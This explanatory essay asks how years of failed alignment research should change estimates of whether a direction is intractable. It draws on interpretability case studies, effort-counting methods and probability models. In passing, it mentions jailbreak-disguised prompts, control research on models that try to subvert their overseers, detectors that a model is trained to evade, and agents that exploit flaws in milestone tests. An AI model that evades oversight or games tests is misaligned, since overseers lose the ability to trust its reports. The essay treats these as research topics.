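# When years of failed effort show that an alignment research direction is intractable

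## The judgment to be made and the terms it needs

AI alignment researchers try to make artificial intelligence systems act on the intentions and values of the people who build and use them. Many of the field's questions are new, and nobody can say in advance how much work an answer will take. Many researchers have worked on some of these questions for years with little to show for it. The people who fund or lead such work eventually have to ask whether it is intractable and whether to stop.

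Two cases come up often in arguments about this. Adversarial robustness is the problem of making a model classify inputs correctly even when someone has altered them slightly to fool it, for instance by changing a photograph's pixels by amounts no viewer would notice. Even the simplest version, which strictly limits the size of the change, remains largely unsolved after a decade of research, as Rando, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Position* (2025). Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training a model to report what it knows rather than what a human would believe. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* credits the idea to Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center. The problem is hardest when something has tampered with the sensors that people would use to check the model's answer.

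### Problem, approach and research direction

A *problem* is the question to be answered. An *approach* is one way of trying to solve a problem, and a problem may have many. A *research direction* is a problem together with the family of approaches that a group is pursuing on it. People in funding meetings tend to use the three terms interchangeably, and then someone cites the failure of one approach as a reason to give up on the whole problem.

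Verdicts on whether a research direction is intractable can differ widely, as they do in interpretability research. The problem there is to explain, in terms a person can follow, what a neural network is computing. The research direction, usually called ambitious mechanistic interpretability, is the attempt to reverse-engineer networks completely. One of its methods is the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few active units. Researchers hope that each unit stands for one recognisable concept.

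In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported that sparse autoencoders had done worse than a simpler method at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. The test included prompts disguised by jailbreaks (wordings that get round a model's safeguards) that were not in the training data. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activity, was almost perfect. A detector built on a single autoencoder unit could not even fit the training examples. One built on about twenty units fitted them but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts, and training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Other groups also had disappointing results, and the team moved its effort elsewhere. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) later found, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, that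 autoencoders recovered only 9 percent of the true features in artificial data where those features were known beforehand.

None of this is a reason to abandon the problem. Smith and colleagues still called the interpretation of concepts inside language models "a crucial problem", and the success of the plain probe suggests that the model contained readable information about harmful intent.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) gave a third verdict on the direction. The team said it was disappointed with the progress of ambitious reverse-engineering, both its own and other people's, and advised most additional researchers to work on concrete safety tasks instead. But it acknowledged that it "can't rule out" success with more time and investment.

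*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, written the same month by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team in a personal capacity, argues that it was too early to declare the direction dead. The argument rests on a different approach, which trains new models with sparse internal circuits. In 2022 researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to account for one simple behaviour. The newer method accounts for behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. This is decent evidence that the direction still contains a viable approach, but much weaker evidence about the models that matter most. The method works on small models built for the purpose, and the essay acknowledges that it cannot itself scale to the largest ones.

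So a person can believe, without contradiction, that sparse autoencoders are a poor tool, that complete reverse-engineering may not succeed, and that reading a model's concepts is as urgent as ever.

### Four meanings of "intractable"

Suppose a group has put 100 researcher-years into a direction, where a researcher-year is one person working full time for one year, and someone now calls the direction intractable. That word can mean several things, so it helps to ask which one they mean before acting on it.

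*Intractable* may mean *impossible*. One commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argued roughly that no human could fully understand an AI system, because it takes in more of the world's detail than a human mind can hold. No one could therefore answer arbitrary questions about the system unaided. If the argument is sound, more money won't help and work towards that goal should end. People can then work on a weaker version of the problem that may be soluble, and anyone who was counting on the original solution needs a new plan. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* applies the point to the whole field. It argues that if alignment is a project on the scale of the Apollo programme, about $200 billion in current money, the world can afford it and should pay, but if alignment is impossible, the only rational course is to enforce a pause on AI development. A record of failure cannot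 establish impossibility on its own, because even a long one is compatible with someone finding a solution later.

A problem may also be *possible at a cost above its value*. A common framework for comparing problems, set out in *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, makes the comparison explicit:

impact of one more unit of resources = importance × tractability × neglectedness

Importance here is the impact gained for each percent of the problem solved. Tractability is the percent of the problem solved for each percent increase in resources, and neglectedness is the percent increase in resources from adding one more unit. In ordinary use, tractability means the progress expected from one more unit of effort, which is the product of tractability and neglectedness as defined here. One more researcher-year is a 1 percent increase for a direction that has already received 100 and a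 10 percent increase for one that has received ten. The product of importance and tractability must therefore be ten times as high in the first direction for the extra year to have the same impact.

A direction that fails this test should shrink until the last researcher-year spent on it is worthwhile, which need not mean abandoning it. A change in costs can reverse the judgment. Google DeepMind gave this sort of reason for cutting back on sparse autoencoders, saying that the technique had uses but that they did not seem to justify the field's level of investment.

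Other solutions are *possible, but not in time*. This verdict depends on a deadline, which in alignment has been moving closer. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that 2027 will probably bring AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers, unless developers deliberately slow down. A direction that needs fifteen more years of human work looks hopeless on that schedule. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, favours work that can pay off within six to twelve months. He recommends that technical researchers outside the AI companies lay the technical groundwork for a pause and gather evidence of risk, though he still wants some people to work on alignment itself.

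Vladimir Nesov makes a serious reply to this in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025). He argues that even a hopelessly incomplete agenda can guide future AI researchers, and that without it people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgment. Commenters answered that distant theory takes time away from work on existing systems, and one guessed that short timelines still make such research about ten times less useful. Nesov's case depends on capable and trustworthy AI researchers arriving before the danger does, and on the unfinished work pointing in the right direction. Where those conditions look plausible, the sensible response to an agenda that will finish too late is to move most people to work that can finish in time and have the rest prepare the agenda for a successor to continue.

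Finally, a direction may be *blocked for now*, unable to advance until some missing capability, tool or result arrives. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) proposes such a missing piece for adversarial robustness. The paper examines the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a class such as "cat" and estimates its dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which those images can vary. For a standard network and small images described by 3,072 numbers, the estimate was about 3,060, compared with about 10 for natural images of a class. The images the network classifies as cats therefore fill nearly the whole space of possible images, and almost any picture is a short step from one of them. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets resisted attack better, but even the most robust remained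 far from the figure for natural images.

If that diagnosis is right, further work on defences that leave the dimension high will keep failing, while work on the dimension itself might make progress possible. A correlation across 18 networks does not prove the diagnosis, and Salvatore and colleagues claim only a likely prerequisite. But the example shows that anyone who judges a direction "blocked" should name the missing piece, so that a funder can pay for that piece directly or wait for it and then restart the work. Google DeepMind similarly advises waiting for models to improve when present ones offer only very poor test cases for a question.

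A blocked research direction and an impossible one can look the same to the people working on them. In both cases, able people work hard and make no progress. The difference matters because a group that mistakes a blocked direction for an impossible one has no reason to try again when what it lacked becomes available.

### Why a lack of success is evidence

A long run of research without success is more likely if a problem is hard than if it is easy, so it should raise the estimate of difficulty. How much it should do so depends on how likely success would have been by now if the problem were easy. Similarly, someone who opens the refrigerator and sees no milk can conclude that there is none, because a carton would be hard to miss, but someone who glances across a lawn for a lost contact lens and sees nothing has learned almost nothing about whether it is there.

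*How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (Owen Cotton-Barratt, Global Priorities Project, 2014) offers a simple model. It defines a problem's *difficulty* as the total effort at which someone would solve it, which nobody knows beforehand. If the invented group has spent its 100 researcher-years and would have recognised a solution, then the difficulty is more than 100, and belief shifts to the higher figures. Turning that shift into a number takes an assumption about which difficulties were plausible at the start. The model leaves out impossible problems. In the discussion below the post, Cotton-Barratt suggests roughly correcting for this by estimating the chance that a solution is possible at all and multiplying the value of the work by that chance. If the chance is one in four, the work is worth a quarter of what it would be worth if a solution certainly existed.

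The condition that the group would have recognised success matters a great deal. Google DeepMind's team says that in the first six months after an influential early paper on sparse autoencoders, it learned little about whether they would be useful. Much of what it measured was how accurately the autoencoders reproduced a model's activity with few active units. Those scores improved, but nobody could say what the improvement meant for practical use. The team learned far more from tests on practical tasks.

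Even then, Smith and colleagues noted, a single failure changed the estimate only a little, because it was not yet clear which tasks would suit the method. They gave more weight to the pattern of results across several groups that had looked for tasks on which sparse autoencoders beat simpler methods. If sparse autoencoders were a big step forward in interpretability, such tasks should have been easy to find.

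A failure may also be evidence about both the approach and the problem. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, models a solver who knows neither which approaches are sound nor how hard the problem is. Each failure makes the current approach look worse and the problem look harder. As a result, the best strategy sometimes returns to an approach the solver had dropped, which never happens in the model when the difficulty is known.

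### Leaving too early and staying too long

Because the evidence is uncertain, a group may leave too early, by stopping work that would have succeeded with a reasonable amount of time and money, or stay too long, by continuing work that would not.

A field that leaves a research direction too early loses the solution. The people who understood the problem may also scatter, and a later group may be slow to rebuild their knowledge. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* worried about a similar loss across generations, with newcomers to AI safety giving up on fundamental science "before they even know what they've given up on". Another replied that most progress comes from modest, incremental work, so a bias towards it is reasonable if it can reduce the risk enough.

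Researchers who stay too long in a direction give up the work they would have done elsewhere. If ten of them stay for three unproductive years, they use up 30 researcher-years that could have gone into, say, monitoring today's models or trying another approach to the same problem. That time at least appears in a budget, whereas what is lost by leaving too early is not recorded anywhere, because nobody sees the result that would have come.

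Some pressures lead people to stay too long rather than leave too soon. In an extension of his model, Wu considers an entrepreneur who depends on an investor, and finds that the entrepreneur spends too long on each approach and tries new ones too rarely, even though both want success as fast as possible.

Both errors can occur in one field at the same time. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth imagines two newcomers. Alice spends a few months on ELK, correctly sees that she has no traction, and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, a proposal for supervising AI systems by having them argue opposing sides before a judge. He gets small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. In Wentworth's view, Bob has brought no important problem closer to a solution. Each decision looks sensible on its own, yet the field drifts towards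 whatever is easy. One reviewer of the essay objected that much of this drift is correct prioritisation by tractability. The disagreement is about whether Bob's results are relevant to a problem that matters, which cannot be determined from his rate of output.

Which error is worse depends partly on how easily a group can undo it. Leaving too early does fairly little harm if a few people can keep the direction alive and others can rejoin when something changes. With a deadline a year or two away, there may be no time to come back. A group can also usually cut back without stopping entirely. Smith and colleagues moved away from sparse autoencoders but kept them as a tool, and said they might return for a particularly important and tractable line of work or after significant progress on the method's core flaws.

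## Counting the effort and deciding what would have been progress

"Years of failed effort" can describe the work of four people or four hundred, so anyone judging a research direction first has to count the *effective effort* spent on it, which is the number of researcher-years excluding duplicated work and work not aimed at the problem. Overestimating it makes the problem look harder than it has proved to be.

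### From a history to a number

The count starts with a list of who worked on the direction, for how long, and with what share of their time. Suppose the invented group's papers, grant reports and staff pages show 200 researcher-years of work. That list leaves out failed attempts that nobody wrote up, so the group asks former members, funders and supervisors of student projects what else people tried. This adds another 40 researcher-years, for a nominal total of 240.

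The group then rereads each project and asks whether complete success would have brought a solution closer. Some projects would have produced only a tidier benchmark or a tool for a neighbouring question. Those projects took up 90 researcher-years, which leaves 150.

Duplication comes next. Two teams that each spend a year on the same idea, unaware of each other, have explored about one year's worth of ideas. The second failure has some value, because it makes a simple mistake by the first team less likely, but it shouldn't count in full. Weak attempts get similar treatment. A three-month student project adds almost nothing if another team pursued the same approach properly for three years. (If the student project was the only attempt, the approach is close to untried, and the group should record that.) In the invented direction every weak attempt was a poorer version of something done better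 elsewhere, so a single discount of one third covers both:

(200 + 40 − 90) × 2/3 = 100 effective researcher-years

Both deductions are judgment calls. If side questions took only 60 researcher-years and duplication took a quarter of the rest, 135 remain. If side questions took 120 and duplication took half the rest, 60 remain. The group can work with 100 as long as it remembers that range. It would also help to have two people make the count separately, one who hopes the direction will continue and one who doesn't.

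Multiplying today's headcount by the age of a direction overstates the effort spent on it if the direction has grown. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the third in a series of annual surveys from Arb Research, puts the field's growth at around 20 percent a year. A direction that has grown at that rate for ten years and now employs 30 people has used about 150 researcher-years, half of the 300 that multiplying would give. One tally of AI safety organisations made this mistake by assigning each organisation its 2025 staff count for every year since its founding, so it counted 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010.

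### How many people work on what

Few directions have had their effort counted this carefully, but rough headcounts exist. The estimates below, from Arb Research, cover the year to November 2025 and are in full-time equivalents. One full-time equivalent sustained for a year is one researcher-year.

| Agenda | Aim | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Work out the algorithms inside a network | 100–200 |
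| Sparse coding | Split a model's activity into readable concepts, for instance with sparse autoencoders | 50–100 |
| Extracting latent knowledge | Read what a model knows from its internal activity | 20–40 |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour | 10–100 |
| Control | Get useful work safely out of models that may be trying to subvert their overseers | 5–50 |
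| Heuristic explanations | Explain a network formally enough to predict when a new input will cause extreme behaviour | 1–10 |

These figures are rough. The surveyors spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information. They say they mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", meaning work that people can already write papers about. The same person can appear under several agendas, so the rows don't add up to a total for the field.

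Even so, the table shows that "people have tried for years" may mean little. With 20 to 40 people, work on extracting latent knowledge accumulates 100 nominal researcher-years in two and a half to five years. Work on heuristic explanations, with one to ten people, would take 10 to 100 years to accumulate as much. A decade without a result would therefore be a fairly serious record of failed effort on latent knowledge, but only a slight one on heuristic explanations.

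Headcounts for the whole field depend heavily on what counts as working on the problem. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work "in some sense" on iterative alignment alone, which means improving a model's behaviour by adjusting its outputs in training. Olson (2026) guessed in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

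*PSA*, a 2026 post by two people in AI safety, gives a much narrower count. They wanted to correct the impression that most of their colleagues work directly on aligning superintelligent AI. Their list of those who do consisted of the Alignment Research Center, probably one newly announced organisation, parts of Google DeepMind, and some scattered academics and independents. They classed evaluations, control, policy and demonstrations of misbehaviour as indirect work.

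One commenter estimated that "probably a few hundred" people do direct alignment work, reasoning that techniques developed for present models are likely to stay useful for stronger ones. Another asked why the Alignment Research Center's speculative form of interpretability qualified when work that builds on existing interpretability methods did not. A third thought the post had conflated the problem of finding methods that work at any level of capability with the possibly much easier problem of aligning the first superintelligent systems well enough that they can help align their successors.

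I don't think any of these counts is simply wrong, because each answers a different question. But a group needs to write down its problem before it counts and then stick to that wording. If the invented group had defined its problem broadly enough to include the 90 side years, its effective effort would be 160 years, and it would also have to count whatever those side years achieved. A critic who counts incremental work as part of the failed effort must likewise count its successes.

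### Whether the effort went to the hard part

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth argues that most of the field would fail this test of aim. He compares it to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where the light is. In his view, researchers choose easy problems over ones that might determine whether humanity survives.

His explanation is partly the selection that keeps Bob funded and moves Alice elsewhere, and partly how researchers themselves think. Another of his imagined newcomers, Carol, starts on ELK and notices that tampering with the sensors can make some failures undetectable, which also spoils the training signal. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without relying on the sensors, but within seconds she sees nowhere to begin and turns back to something easier. She justifies the choice later, perhaps by adding a simplifying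 assumption or by saying that her work will help near-term AI systems, which can then solve the rest.

A tally of effort counts Carol's months as work on ELK, though she spent only a few seconds on its central difficulty. Alice spent months learning why the problem is hard, but a count based on papers leaves her out because she has no results to publish. If the field has many more Carols than Alices, less effort has gone into the hard problems than headcounts suggest, and the lack of a solution is weaker evidence that they are intractable.

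The essay mostly assumes an answer to how common Carols are and refers readers elsewhere for the detailed arguments. A critical reviewer found those arguments insufficient and said that Wentworth had some checkable facts wrong, including the technical background of participants in MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. The reviewer added that most work in many fields is poor anyway. A more favourable reviewer thought the description of flinching insightful but doubted that good research has to aim at "the problem" at all, since people with good taste can get far by following their curiosity.

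Another reply was that work which seems to avoid the central problem can turn out to lead to it, as happened with language models. Making neural networks larger was progress towards real intelligence, even though the networks did have weaknesses and critics argued for years that they only matched surface patterns. Wentworth responded by asking whether a piece of work is general enough to remain relevant once the rest of the problem is solved and other things have changed in ways nobody can yet predict.

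That question is worth asking about each project in a tally, whichever side is right about the field as a whole. Wentworth grants that, under his selection model, the easy problems could still be the right ones. The model is a reason to read the projects before counting their authors, but we can't use it to work out how much to deduct from the count.

### Whether researcher-years add up

Even a careful count relies on the assumption that one person's year of work can be added to another's, which Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts. He says researchers "stack" if a skilled team made four times larger would finish in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, able newcomers to alignment who have their own ideas pursue new directions instead. He sees no synergy between the programmes of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two of the field's early theorists,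 and thinks that adding Wentworth speeds up neither. He thinks collaborators and support staff might double one such person's pace. Soares also tried several ways to get research leaders to pursue a single direction together, without success.

Soares offers a deliberately crude model in which every leading researcher's path would succeed, but only after 30 years of study. The first solution then arrives 30 years after the first person started, however many others join. He accepts that real paths differ in length, so newcomers help at least a little.

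A commenter showed that the result depends heavily on the assumption that each path takes a fixed 30 years. If each path instead takes 30 years on average, with the same chance of success in every year, then *n* people working independently will reach the first success after 30/*n* years on average. Ten people would need three years on average, the same as if their work had stacked perfectly.

The same failure also means very different things under the two versions. Suppose the invented direction's 100 effective researcher-years came from twenty people working separately for five years each. If every path takes exactly 30 years, each person still had 25 years to go, and the failure is no evidence against any of the paths. If success could have come in any year, the chance that all twenty would have failed by now is e^(−100/30), or about 4 percent. That would be a strong reason to doubt the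 30-year average.

Most research probably falls in between, with a minimum period of learning and groundwork before adding people starts to help. If that minimum is ten years and the remaining wait for one person averages twenty, having ten people instead of one would bring the first success forward from year 30 to year 12 on average, but no number of people could bring it below year 10. A group should therefore record how its 100 researcher-years were spread out, because five people working for twenty years can test slow ideas that fifty people working for two years cannot.

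Some commenters who replied to Soares were more hopeful about stacking. One pointed to mechanistic interpretability and to scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI on tasks that people struggle to check. Several groups work on each, and both areas have grown substantially. Growth alone doesn't show that the groups speed one another up, since they could be repeating one another's work. Another commenter thought that even separate programmes help newcomers, who can see in a week which obvious ideas have already run into trouble.

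The commenter who pointed to interpretability also suggested, in the same reply, that if someone has pursued a direction for many years and failed to get anyone else on board, one explanation is that the direction is not very productive. The commenter added that other explanations are possible in any given case.

Researchers staying away from a direction is evidence against it, but the strength of that evidence depends on their reasons. A direction that takes years to learn and yields no early papers would struggle to recruit even if it were the right one, as Wentworth's account of selection would predict. One capable person who studied the work closely and left over a specific flaw is more informative than ten who never looked. It also helps to keep this evidence separate from the tally of effort. If nobody joined a direction, little effort has gone into it, so its lack of results is weak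 evidence, but people's reasons for declining may still be very informative.

### Naming progress in advance

The record should also include what the effort achieved. If a group chooses its measures of progress afterwards, supporters will find progress where critics find none. Naming a few intermediate results before the work starts is better, each with a test, a passing score, a simpler method to beat and a rough estimate of the effort needed to reach it.

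Suppose a group wants to detect when a model asserts something it believes to be false, including on questions that people cannot check. Its first milestone might be a detector trained on one kind of lie that also catches another kind. The next might be to do this better than asking the model whether it lied. A harder one would be a detector that still works after a second team has trained the model to evade detection. Each milestone is closer to the case that matters, and the group could fail at any of them. Accuracy on the original kind of lie doesn't belong on the list, because the group could keep raising it without learning whether the method works on other kinds.

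A good milestone is much easier to reach if the direction is sound than if it isn't. Suppose a group thinks it has an 80 percent chance of reaching some result if its direction is viable and a 20 percent chance if it is hopeless. Then both success and failure are evidence about whether the direction is viable. If the chance is 80 percent either way, neither is, even if the result makes a good paper. Often the best way to find a good milestone is to ask a sceptic which results would change their mind.

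Measures give a false impression of progress when people can improve them without getting nearer to a solution. Examples include sparse autoencoder scores, which rose for months without showing whether the technique was useful, and the number of papers on adversarial robustness, which reached the thousands. Bob's steady output on debate may be another example, if Wentworth is right about it.

The opposite error, false failure, comes from a measure that misses real advances. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) describes an agenda in which researchers apply simple tools such as probes to concrete safety problems and judge them by proxy tasks, which stand in for the real ones. A probe that reliably exposes a model's hidden goal is a success by that standard, but someone who demands a complete account of the network would score it close to zero. A team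 halfway to a complete account may have nothing yet that beats a probe, so it would count as a failure on the proxy tasks.

The measure of progress has to fit the way the direction is supposed to help. Theoretical work may have no benchmark, and its milestone could be a proof or a counterexample that rules out a family of proposals. Alice's better understanding of why ELK is hard could count as progress if she wrote it down and it saved the next person from repeating months of her work. But if researchers can't name any result they might fail to reach, the difficulty of measuring their progress is no reason to be more patient with the direction.

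### Counting work by AI agents

Headcounts leave out the growing share of work done by AI systems. Arb Research estimated that safety teams made up from under 1 percent to under 5 percent of staff at five large AI companies, with the note "Not counting the AIs". AI systems are now solving mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, so it would be wrong to count their work as zero, but also wrong to count each running copy as a researcher.

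A workable method is to estimate how long skilled people would have needed for the same work, then make the usual deductions. The invented direction's 100 researcher-years were all human. Suppose that next year its agents run experiments that would have taken people 60 researcher-years. Half of that work is on side questions, and two thirds of the rest is small variations on ideas already tried. The agents have then added 10 effective researcher-years, for a total of 110. Duplication should usually be discounted more heavily for agents than for people, because copies of one model share the same training and are likely to try the same ideas.

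The gain from agents also depends on which part of the work they speed up. If a team spends half its time running experiments and half deciding what to try, agents that run experiments ten times as fast will make the team only about 1.8 times as fast overall. If progress depends on a new idea, the gain may be smaller still. But agents that could also do the thinking faster might shorten Soares's 30-year paths, which adding more people could not do. A group should therefore record the agents' contribution and what they did separately, rather than in one total.

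Agents make unpublished failures easier to count if someone keeps the logs. They also make false progress easier to produce, since an agent told to reach a milestone can try thousands of ways to pass the test, including some that exploit a flaw in it. Groups that use them should withhold at least one test for each milestone from the agents until the end.

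## How far failure should lower the estimate

By its own count, the hypothetical group has put in 100 effective researcher-years without finding a solution. How pessimistic the group should now be depends on what it could reasonably have expected before the work began. Cotton-Barratt's model quantifies that expectation.

### From a starting belief to a chance of success

Let *D* be the problem's difficulty, the total effort it takes to solve. Before the work starts, the group chooses a lower bound *x*, below which a solution would astonish everyone, and an upper bound *y*, by which it would expect to have one. Suppose these are 10 and 10,000 researcher-years. The group has no idea where *D* falls between them, even to the nearest factor of ten, so it gives each doubling the same probability. For example, *D* is as likely to lie between 10 and 20 as between 2,000 and 4,000. This starting belief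 is called a log-uniform prior. Cotton-Barratt offers it as a rough approximation of the smooth, single-peaked curve that a person's real beliefs would probably follow.

The chance of success by a total effort *z* is then the share of the range that the effort has covered, measured in logarithms:

chance of success by *z* = ln(*z*/*x*) / ln(*y*/*x*)

For *z* = 100 this is ln 10 / ln 1,000, or one third. At the outset the group would have given itself a one-in-three chance of finding a solution by now, so its failure had a probability of two thirds and is hardly surprising.

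The failure rules out every difficulty below 100. The group deletes that part of the range and scales up the rest so that the probabilities again add up to one. What remains is log-uniform between *z* and *y*, and the chance that a further amount of effort *d* brings success is

ln((*z* + *d*)/*z*) / ln(*y*/*z*)

The lower bound has dropped out. When *d* is a single researcher-year and *z* is large, the top line is very close to 1/*z*, which gives

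chance per further researcher-year = 1 / (*z* × ln(*y*/*z*))

After 100 researcher-years without success, the chance that one more researcher-year succeeds is about 0.22 percent. If the group doubles its total effort, so that *d* equals *z*, the chance is ln 2 / ln 100, or 15 percent. Counting doublings gives the same result without logarithms. There are about ten doublings between 10 and 10,000 researcher-years. The group has used 3.3 of them, and *D* is equally likely to lie in any of the 6.6 that remain, so the chance that it lies in the next one is 1 / 6.6, or 15 percent.

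### Chance per year and chance per doubling

The log-uniform prior stops abruptly at *y*, and nobody really believes that a problem which has resisted 9,999 researcher-years must give way in the next one. A Pareto distribution has no such edge. Under it, the chance that a problem stays unsolved while total effort grows *k*-fold is *k*^(−*a*), where a larger *a*, called the shape, means an easier problem. The chance per further researcher-year is then simply

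*a* / *z*

and the chance in the next doubling is 1 − 2^(−*a*), however much effort has already failed. With *a* = 0.235 it is 15 percent at 100 researcher-years, and still 15 percent at 100,000.

One reason to expect this form is Laplace's rule of succession, which says that an event that has not happened in *n* trials has a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of happening on the next. In *Predicting AGI*, Fallenstein and Mennen (2013) used a version of the rule to justify a Pareto distribution for the arrival of a clear path to human-level AI. In *The Lindy Effect*, Ord (2023) works through the mechanism for things that may end at any moment, and the same mechanism applies to problems that someone may solve at any moment.

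Suppose every researcher-year has the same unknown chance of success, and every value from zero to some maximum initially seems equally likely. A long run of failures makes the high values implausible. After *z* failed researcher-years, the estimated chance of success in the next one approaches 1/*z*, so it is about 1 percent after 100 failures and 0.1 percent after 1,000. The estimate falls because people learn that the problem was probably hard all along, even though its difficulty hasn't changed. It can fall this far only if very low success rates are considered possible. If the group knew that each year had at least a 1 percent chance, its estimate could never fall below that.

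Ord's derivation gives a shape of 1, under which the next doubling of effort has a 50 percent chance of success. That is much higher than 15 percent, and the mathematics doesn't determine which shape suits alignment problems. Cotton-Barratt thinks people will find it easier to estimate an upper bound than a shape, which is a good reason to prefer the log-uniform version for rough work.

Under both the log-uniform prior and the Pareto distribution, the chance of success per researcher-year is roughly inversely proportional to the effort already spent, but the chance of success in the next doubling of effort doesn't fall. Going from 100 failed researcher-years to 1,000 cuts the chance per year to a fifth under the log-uniform prior and to a tenth under the Pareto distribution.

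No fixed number of years therefore shows that a direction is intractable. If the group's upper bound had been 1,000 years, then after 100 years of failure the chance of success in the next doubling of effort would be 30 percent. If the bound had been a million years, the chance would be 7.5 percent.

Even if the chance of success stays the same with each doubling of effort, each doubling takes twice as many researcher-years as the one before. At 100 researcher-years, the group needs about 6.6 researcher-years for each percentage point of success. At 1,000 it would need 33, or 66 if the Pareto version is right. A direction can be worth continuing at 6.6 researcher-years per percentage point but not at 33 or 66.

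How this plays out over time depends on whether the direction is growing. Ten people who never recruit need ten years for the next doubling of their total effort and twenty for the one after. If a direction's total effort grows by 20 percent a year, it doubles in less than four years, and with the Pareto shape above, the chance of success stays at around 4 percent a year while the growth lasts. Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* uses the same idea to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person. It treats each 1 percent increase in total researcher-years as one more trial.

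### When there may be no solution

So far the calculation has assumed that a solution exists. Suppose instead that the group began with a 20 percent suspicion that the problem was impossible. An impossible problem was certain to produce failure, while a soluble one had a two-thirds chance of doing so by now. Bayes' rule then raises the suspicion to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 2/3) = 27 percent

The next doubling can only succeed in the other 73 percent of cases, so its chance falls from 15 percent to 11 percent. The same calculation at other levels of effort gives these figures:

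| Researcher-years without success | Chance in the next year, if soluble | Chance in the next doubling, if soluble | Chance that it is impossible | Chance in the next doubling, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4% | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| 100 | 0.22% | 15% | 27% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 0.043% | 30% | 43% | 17% |
| 5,000 | 0.029% | 100% | 71% | 29% |

In the last column, a direction with 1,000 failed researcher-years appears more likely to succeed in its next doubling than one with 100, even though the estimated probability that it is impossible has risen to 43 percent. This is an artefact of the upper bound. The group assumed at the start that a soluble problem would be solved within 10,000 researcher-years, so each failure leaves the remaining probability of success spread over fewer doublings, with only one left at 5,000.

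The Pareto distribution has no upper bound, so continued failure doesn't confine the remaining probability to a shrinking range. With the same 20 percent suspicion that the direction is intractable, a shape of 0.235 and a starting point of 10 researcher-years, the overall chance of success in the next doubling of effort is 11 percent at 100 researcher-years, 9 percent at 1,000 and 7 percent at 10,000. This gradual decline is much more reasonable. A group whose estimate rises as its failures accumulate should check whether it still believes its upper bound on the effort required.

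The more likely early success seemed, the more years of failure should raise the suspicion that a problem is impossible. Davidson's report starts with a 20 percent chance that AGI is impossible and updates on the failure to build it between 1956 and 2020. That chance rises to 21 percent for someone who had put the chance of success in the first year at 1 in 1,000, to 29 percent for someone who had started at 1 in 100, and to 52 percent for someone who had started at 1 in 20.

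A commenter on the Global Priorities Project post described an engineer who gives a bridge design a 25 percent chance of being possible, and who would drop below 10 percent after working on it without success for some time. That drop is justified only if the engineer would have had about a two-in-three chance of finding a design in that time, had one been possible. The group's 100 researcher-years had only a one-in-three chance of producing a solution, so their failure doesn't justify so large a drop.

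A group that raises its estimate of impossibility should say exactly what it now thinks is impossible. In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős made a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that mathematicians generally believed it until an OpenAI model found a counterexample in May 2026. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* describes how a mathematician using AI showed that the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when certain functions can be run in reverse, is false in three or more dimensions. Anyone who had spent years trying to prove either conjecture in full was bound to fail, even though the question of whether it was true could be answered.

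### Where the inputs can mislead

The bounds are the weakest part of the calculation, because the group made them up. Using their logarithms reduces the effect of errors. Raising the upper bound a thousandfold, from 1,000 to a million, changes the chance of success in the next doubling only by a factor of four. The lower bound affects only the suspicion of impossibility, which would now be 33 percent if the bound were 1 researcher-year instead of 10, and 22 percent if it were 50.

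Errors in counting effort also barely change the chance per doubling. The group's count could plausibly have been anywhere from 60 to 135 researcher-years, and over that range the chance per doubling rises only from 14 to 16 percent, but the chance per researcher-year falls by nearly half, from 0.33 to 0.17 percent.

Cotton-Barratt suggests a check on whether the group knows little enough about the problem's difficulty for the model to apply. No range from some difficulty to ten times that difficulty should hold more than about 30 percent of the starting probability. The group's prior puts 33 percent in each factor of ten, so it narrowly fails, although it passes once 20 percent is assigned to the problem being impossible. After the failure, only two factors of ten are left, each with half the probability. That would be remarkably confident for people who have learned only that the difficulty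 is above 100, which is another reason to revisit the upper bound.

Sometimes a bound on the effort required reflects real knowledge. If any solution would need 1,000 researcher-years of routine checking on top of the unknown part, then failure after 100 should not lower the estimate. If a slow method would certainly work after 100,000, the probability distribution over the effort required should have a spike there, and the open question is whether anyone can find a faster one.

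The model also treats success as all or nothing. Cotton-Barratt agreed with a commenter that this is not always realistic, and a companion piece looks at a field made up of many separate problems. Suppose the problems' difficulties are spread evenly over several factors of ten and are unrelated to their benefits. Each tenfold range of difficulty then contains about as many problems as the one before it but takes ten times as much effort to solve. Each doubling of total effort therefore brings roughly the same benefit, a pattern economists would call logarithmic returns.

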